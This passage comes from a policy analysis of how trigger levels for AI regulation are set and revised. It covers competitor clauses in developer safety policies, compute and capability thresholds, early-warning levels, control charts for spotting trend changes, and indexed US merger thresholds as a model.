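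Neither promise applies if Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation it was worried about. Anthropic would still "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but it doesn't have to. The promises also don't apply if Anthropic lacks good information about its competitors, a problem OpenAI complains of when making its own safety decisions.

OpenAI's policy has a similar exception. The company announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

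The reasoning resembles the American case for raising export limits on computers that buyers could already get elsewhere. If a dangerous capability is freely available, one company's safeguards prevent little harm. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, also argues that honesty about these constraints is better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice". It adds that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies respond.

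The objection is that a standard based on competitors moves with the trend it was supposed to limit. Suppose every company may release a model that adds no more than 10% to the risk of the most dangerous one on the market. Each increase is small, but after ten successive releases that each add the full 10%, the permitted risk is 2.6 times as high. The fixed comparison years in the capability thresholds prevent this drift when a company measures a model, but competitor clauses allow it when the company decides how to respond to the result.

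Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that the new policy abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying Mythos and filtering biological requests aggressively. The policy has some protection against drift. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and an oversight trust must both approve the report, and it must acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms.

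Both companies have also slowed down when no rule clearly required it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. These delays show that a company can accept some competitive disadvantage. But they lasted weeks or months, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

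A shared threshold would remove much of the reason for competitor clauses. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers agree on successive capability thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. It favours defining the thresholds by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely next tokens.

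Unlike a benchmark, perplexity has no maximum score to saturate, but its value depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki adds that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

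## What the cases share, and how trigger levels can be set and revised

A perplexity threshold like the one OpenAI proposes would still need somebody to pick a number using today's models and change it as models improve. All eight cases have this problem, from flood walls to company policies. They differ in how fast the measured quantity changes, who can revise the level, and what goes wrong if nobody does.

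### The eight cases compared

| Case | Measured quantity | What it stands for | Trend | Who revises the level, and how fast | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood design levels | Highest flow each year | Danger of flooding | Often too weak to detect in 40 years of data | Engineers, as records grow | More floods above the level than planned, if the trend is real |
| US export limits on computers | Theoretical operations a second | Military usefulness | Processors 1.5× faster a year | The President and Commerce Department; nine levels in 14 years, with one gap of almost four | Too many: ordinary one-processor machines |
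| EU threshold of 10^25 | Training compute | High-impact capabilities | Largest runs grow 5× a year | The Commission; no change since 2023 | Too many: previous-generation models |
| US threshold of 10^26 | Training compute, plus revenue for the full duties | Being at the frontier | Largest runs grow 5× a year | State legislatures; probably 2028 at the earliest | None at first, later a growing number |
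| Capable models below the thresholds | Training compute | Capability | Compute for a given capability falls about 3× a year, perhaps much faster | The Commission can designate single models | Too few: R1 in Europe, probably GPT-5 in the US |
| Time horizons and capability indices | Task length or combined score | General capability | Time horizon doubles every three to four months | METR and Epoch AI, when they change tasks or methods | No reliable measurement above 16 hours |
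| Benchmark cut-offs | Test scores | High-impact capabilities | One test went from 5% to 98% in 14 months | The regulator, every six months if it adopts the proposal | Too many, then no way to separate the best models |
| Developers' own policies | Tests and expert judgement | A specific danger | OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in seven months | The company; nine versions of Anthropic's policy in under three years | Crossings that nobody can confirm or rule out |

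The size of the error depends on how far the measured quantity moves between revisions. If it grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of g^r over the r years between revisions. If a river's yearly flood probability rises 3% a year, it will be about a third higher after ten years. Processors became more than four times as fast while the export limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS. The largest known training run has grown tenfold since the EU agreed on the AI Act, from 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra (Kumar and Manning's figure) to 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4.

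Frequent revision of a threshold helps only if someone can still measure the quantity it is based on. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy about every four months. Effective compute growing 15× a year would rise only 2.6-fold in that time, but Anthropic still had trouble determining whether its models had passed the threshold for AI research.

A compute threshold can also cover models it should exclude while missing models it should cover. The EU's threshold covers the outdated Claude 3.7 Sonnet but misses R1. Raising it enough to exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet would miss even more models like R1, and lowering it to cover those models would also bring in more outdated ones.

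The flood case differs from the rest because a river doesn't change in response to the height of a wall. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall below the American export limits, and a developer can change how it trains a model or what it reports. So a trend estimated before a rule exists may not continue once companies have a reason to stay below its trigger level.

### Absolute danger or distance from the frontier

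Whether a threshold should move depends mainly on whether the harm comes from what a model can do or from how it compares with other models. One test is whether the model would still be dangerous if it were only the fiftieth best in the world. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be, so the threshold for that danger should stay at the same capability however capable other models become.

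Other reasons for scrutiny fade as better models appear. The newest models need watching partly because their abilities are unknown, but that reason is mostly gone once people have tested and used a model for two years.

Cyberattacks are somewhere in between. A model that finds flaws in well-protected software is very dangerous when only an attacker has it. If defenders get an equally good model first and fix the flaws it finds, the same model poses less risk a year later. But that depends on people installing the fixes, so a regulator would need evidence that they have before raising the trigger level.

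Export controls addressed the two kinds of harm together, so no single limit could serve both purposes once Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's two bounds crossed. AI regulators could avoid this problem by using one trigger to find the newest models and separate triggers for specific dangers.

### Five rules on one series

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^25 FLOP in year 0 and grows 5× a year, while algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year. After three years, the largest run uses 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, and reaching a given capability takes 1/27 of the compute it took in year 0.

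Every rule starts with a level of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the largest run:

- A fixed level stays at 10^24.
- A scheduled rise multiplies the level by four each year, because the drafters slightly underestimated growth.
- A frontier-connected level stays at a tenth of the largest run to date.
- A constant-capability level falls by a factor of three each year.
- A lagging review sets the level once a year at a tenth of the previous year's largest run.

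The last column assumes 16 new models a year in each order of magnitude of compute. This is the top of the range of medians that Kumar and Manning give for the models nearest the largest training run.

| Rule | Level in year 3 (FLOP) | Largest run divided by the level, in years 1, 2 and 3 | Year-0 compute for the same capability, in year 3 | New models covered in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^24 | 50; 250; 1,250 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 50 |
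| Scheduled rise | 6.4 × 10^25 | 12.5; 15.6; 19.5 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 21 |
| Frontier-connected | 1.25 × 10^26 | 10; 10; 10 | 3.4 × 10^27 | 16 |
| Constant capability | 3.7 × 10^22 | 150; 2,250; 33,750 | 10^24 | 72 |
| Lagging review | 2.5 × 10^25 | 50; 50; 50 | 6.8 × 10^26 | 27 |

By year 3, the fixed level covers about three times as many new models a year as the frontier-connected one. Yet a developer can stay just below the fixed level with a model as capable as one trained with almost 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in year 0, which is more capable than any model that existed when the rule began.

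The constant-capability level would catch such a model, but at the chip prices used earlier for SB 1047's cost test, a training run at that level would cost about $50,000 in year 3, which many university departments could afford. The count of 72 is probably too low, because databases of notable models leave out most small ones. The level also depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. If efficiency improved 6× a year instead of 3×, the level would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest that a date condition could exempt older models when a threshold falls, though they expect it to complicate the rules considerably.

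The scheduled rise does well here because the forecast was nearly right. If the largest run had grown only 2× a year, it would have reached 8 × 10^25 FLOP in year 3, while the schedule would still have raised the level to 6.4 × 10^25. The rule would then have covered only models trained with at least 80% of the largest run's compute. The frontier-connected level would have risen more slowly, in line with the largest run.

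A one-year lag makes the gap between the largest run and the trigger level five times as wide, and the gap reaches a factor of 250 just before each review. A regulator that knows its lag can correct for it by setting the level five times as high at each review, but it then relies on a forecast, as the drafters of the scheduled rise do.

### Setting an early-warning level

A regulator or company that only reacts once a model passes a threshold has no time to prepare. An early-warning level is a lower level that leaves enough time to finish the work. If the measured quantity grows by a factor g each year and the work takes d years, the warning should come when the quantity is at T/g^d, where T is the threshold. Measurements contain errors, so the level also needs a margin:

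log L = log T − d × log g − z × s

L is the early-warning level, s is the standard deviation of the measurement error on the logarithmic scale, and z sets the margin. If the errors are normally distributed, z = 1.64 gives a 95% chance that a model whose true value is T/g^d will measure above L.

The regulator should use a high estimate of growth for g, because a low one makes the warning late. The table applies the formula to a 40-hour time horizon. In its second row, s is 0.48 in natural logarithms, calculated from METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

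| What the level allows for | Time horizon doubles every four months | Time horizon doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of work | 14 hours | 9.6 hours |
| The same, plus measurement error (z = 1.64) | 6.5 hours | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus six months between tests | 2.3 hours | 1.1 hours |

The time between tests (the third row) has to be part of d, because a model can reach the level just after one test and nobody will notice until the next. Monthly tests would raise the 2.3 hours to 5.4, which could save a company several months of unnecessarily early work.

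Claude Opus 4.5 was measured at 5.3 hours in November 2025, so it would have triggered a warning set at 4.4 hours. The fastest of the earlier forecasts put the 40-hour crossing in August 2026, about eight and a half months later, which would have left more than the six months needed for the work.

Compute is easier to measure, so the margin can be smaller. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, six months of work and growth of 6× a year (the top of Epoch AI's range), the early-warning level is 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP without measurement error. It falls to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP if we treat the largest difference between the two methods of estimating training compute, a factor of two, as two standard deviations.

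If the regulator had to infer compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI sometimes does, the error would be much larger. Treating Epoch AI's average error of a factor of 2.2 as one standard deviation gives an early-warning level of 1.1 × 10^25 for a threshold of 10^26, so the EU's present threshold would be a reasonable level to use.

The value of z depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. If each month late does c times as much harm as each month early, the expected harm is lowest when the chance of being on time is c/(1 + c). When c is 3, that chance is 75% and z is 0.67. When c is 19, the chance is 95% and z is 1.64. Raman and colleagues note that capability tests can contain a tolerance for risk that nobody has stated. Publishing z would at least let outsiders see and dispute that tolerance.

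### Using a control chart to call a review

An early-warning level and a scheduled rise both depend on the growth estimate. A regulator can use a control chart to detect when new data no longer fit that estimate. Factories use these charts to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The oldest type, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single measurement is far from normal. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that this chart loses information by ignoring earlier measurements.

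The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations. Let y be a new measurement's distance above its expected value, in standard deviations. The chart keeps a running total:

C_new = max(0, C_old + y − k)

Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary variation from building up. An alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit h. A second total works the same way for values that are too low. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets k at half the shift the user wants to detect, because the chart then detects that shift, on average, at least as soon as any other chart with the same rate of false alarms.

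*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with 15 values whose standard deviation is 5. The mean is 50 for the first seven values and then rises to about 56.5. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the total after the eighth value is 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. At the twelfth value the total reaches 5.9, which exceeds h and triggers an alarm. The Shewhart chart triggers no alarm because no single value is more than three standard deviations from 50.

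To monitor a trend, the regulator would chart deviations from the fitted line on a logarithmic scale. Suppose it records the largest training run every three months, and the records usually lie within a factor of 1.6 (one standard deviation) of a 5× yearly trend. If growth then rises to 10× a year, new runs will lie 0.38 standard deviations above the old line after three months, 0.75 after six and 1.13 after nine.

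The table shows how the limit affects false alarms and delay, with k = 0.5. The times for h = 3 and h = 4 come from a standard approximation, and the last column ignores random variation.

| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a lasting shift of one standard deviation | Alarm after growth rises from 5× to 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 years | 1.6 years | 15 months |
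| 4 | 42 years | 2.1 years | 18 months |
| 5 | 116 years | 2.6 years | 18 months |

A factory may want false alarms to be that rare, since each one stops production. For a regulator, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review, so a limit of 3 or less makes more sense. Delay is worse, because after 18 months of the faster growth, the largest run is 2.8 times the size expected from the old trend. A scheduled level would then cover about seven more new models a year than planned, assuming 16 per order of magnitude.

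*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) states that CUSUM gives the best possible trade-off between false alarms and worst-case detection delay. That result assumes the user knows how the data behave before and after the change. An AI regulator has to estimate the trend from a few runs, and a small error in the slope moves the trend line further from the data each year. If the regulator estimated growth of 5× a year but the true rate had always been 6×, the data would be more than one standard deviation above the line after three years, and CUSUM would eventually raise an alarm although nothing had changed. The regulator should probably still review its estimate in that case.

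Other charts are designed for slopes. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (2025) describes methods that compare the slope in new data with the slope in an earlier training period. Many look for a change of any size, but a regulator would want to ignore changes too small to affect the level. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) uses the ordinary CUSUM to check whether the data entering a machine-learning system have changed, and likewise advises choosing k and h by weighing false alarms against delay.

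The chart restarts from zero after each review, so it is slow to detect when the new trend estimate is also wrong. Starting it at h/2 makes detection much faster. With h = 5, the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation falls from 10.4 measurements to 6.4, while false alarms come every 430 measurements on average instead of every 465.

### How American merger thresholds adjust themselves

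Some laws already contain thresholds that move by formula. In the United States, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. In 2000, Congress amended the law to require the Federal Trade Commission to revise the thresholds every year in line with gross national product, starting with fiscal years that began after September 2004.

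The main threshold was originally $50 million. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* sets it at $133.9 million for 2026, an average increase of just under 5% a year. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) reports that the new figure applied to deals closing on or after 17 February. New thresholds take effect 30 days after publication.

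This threshold can also fall. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Thresholds Adjust Downward for Just Second Time Ever* (2021) describes a cut from $94 million to $92 million after the economy shrank in 2020. The only earlier fall was in 2010. WilmerHale's *HSR Size of Transaction Threshold to Decrease to $92 Million* (2021) shows that the law's other size limits fell in proportion.

The rules put the words "(as adjusted)" next to every figure that should change, so officials can't overlook one. American export officials had no such system and repeatedly forgot to raise the 500-MTOPS limit in their own procedures. The antitrust agency also can't choose the size of the change, and even a very large company can hardly affect the gross national product.

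AI regulators would have trouble copying this arrangement. Nobody publishes an official figure for the largest training run, and a single company can change it. Yearly updates would also be far less accurate. A merger threshold is out of date by about 5% after a year. If the largest run grows 5× a year, a compute threshold would be out of date by 5% after about 11 days and by a factor of five after a year.

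Even the delay in publishing a new figure would matter. The merger thresholds for February 2026 used economic data up to the previous September, about four and a half months earlier. Training compute growing 5× a year would increase by 80% to 90% in that time. The index would therefore need either a short-term forecast or more frequent updates.

The index is also based on the assumption that a merger's importance depends on its size relative to the economy. That assumption is reasonable for competition and resembles the case for a frontier-connected threshold, but it would be wrong for a model that can help make a weapon.

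### Objections to moving levels

Companies need to know their duties before they spend money on a training run. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding projected ranges for future thresholds. If a threshold of 10^26 grew 4× to 6× a year, the projection for six months later would be 2.0 to 2.4 × 10^26. A developer planning a run of two to six months could work with a range that narrow. The projection for a year later would be wider, at 4 to 6 × 10^26.

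The cases also suggest a minimum period between threshold changes, with an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. That procedure weakens the promise of stability, so its conditions should be strict. A regulator could apply a lower threshold only to training runs that start after the change. A higher threshold could take effect immediately, because it removes duties.

Manipulation is a danger mainly when the level depends on one number. Suppose the largest run used 10^27 FLOP and the level is a tenth of that. A company with several models between 1 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP could exempt them all by training one model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which would raise the level to 4 × 10^26. That run would cost about $5.6 billion at the chip prices used earlier, so no company would do it just to avoid paperwork. But a company could easily claim a run it never did, so the regulator should count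 only runs it has verified.

A company could also hide a large run to keep the threshold low, which would burden its smaller competitors. Erben and colleagues suggest basing a frontier-connected threshold on the overall trend in large runs instead of the single largest run, which makes it harder for any one company to shift the threshold. They warn that a permanent expert body wouldn't remove the problem, because a developer could reveal a new capability at a convenient time without releasing the model.

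The hardest objection to answer is that a moving standard only gets looser. The largest run to date can never shrink, so a threshold tied to it can never fall. In the invented series, the frontier-connected level by year 3 exempts models with up to 340 times the effective compute of year 0's largest run, without anyone having decided that those models are safe.

Erben and colleagues would let evaluation results weigh against raising a threshold. A law could also keep a model covered until tests support releasing it from its duties. That would preserve oversight of dangerous older models, but the regulator would have more older models to handle every year. A separate threshold for each serious danger, set at a constant capability, would protect better against loosening, but only if someone can test for that capability.

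None of these safeguards fully replaces the advantages of a fixed level. Anyone can look up a fixed level, no company can shift it by what it trains or discloses, and officials who want to change it have to explain why. An automatic rule could have raised the American export limit just as far, and nobody would have had to write the justifications that GAO criticised.

The default matters too, because agencies often fail to act, and a fixed level then stays where it is. A law could instead raise a reporting threshold on a published schedule unless the regulator gives reasons to hold it. For a threshold based on a specific danger, the safer default is to leave it in place until someone shows that the danger has fallen.
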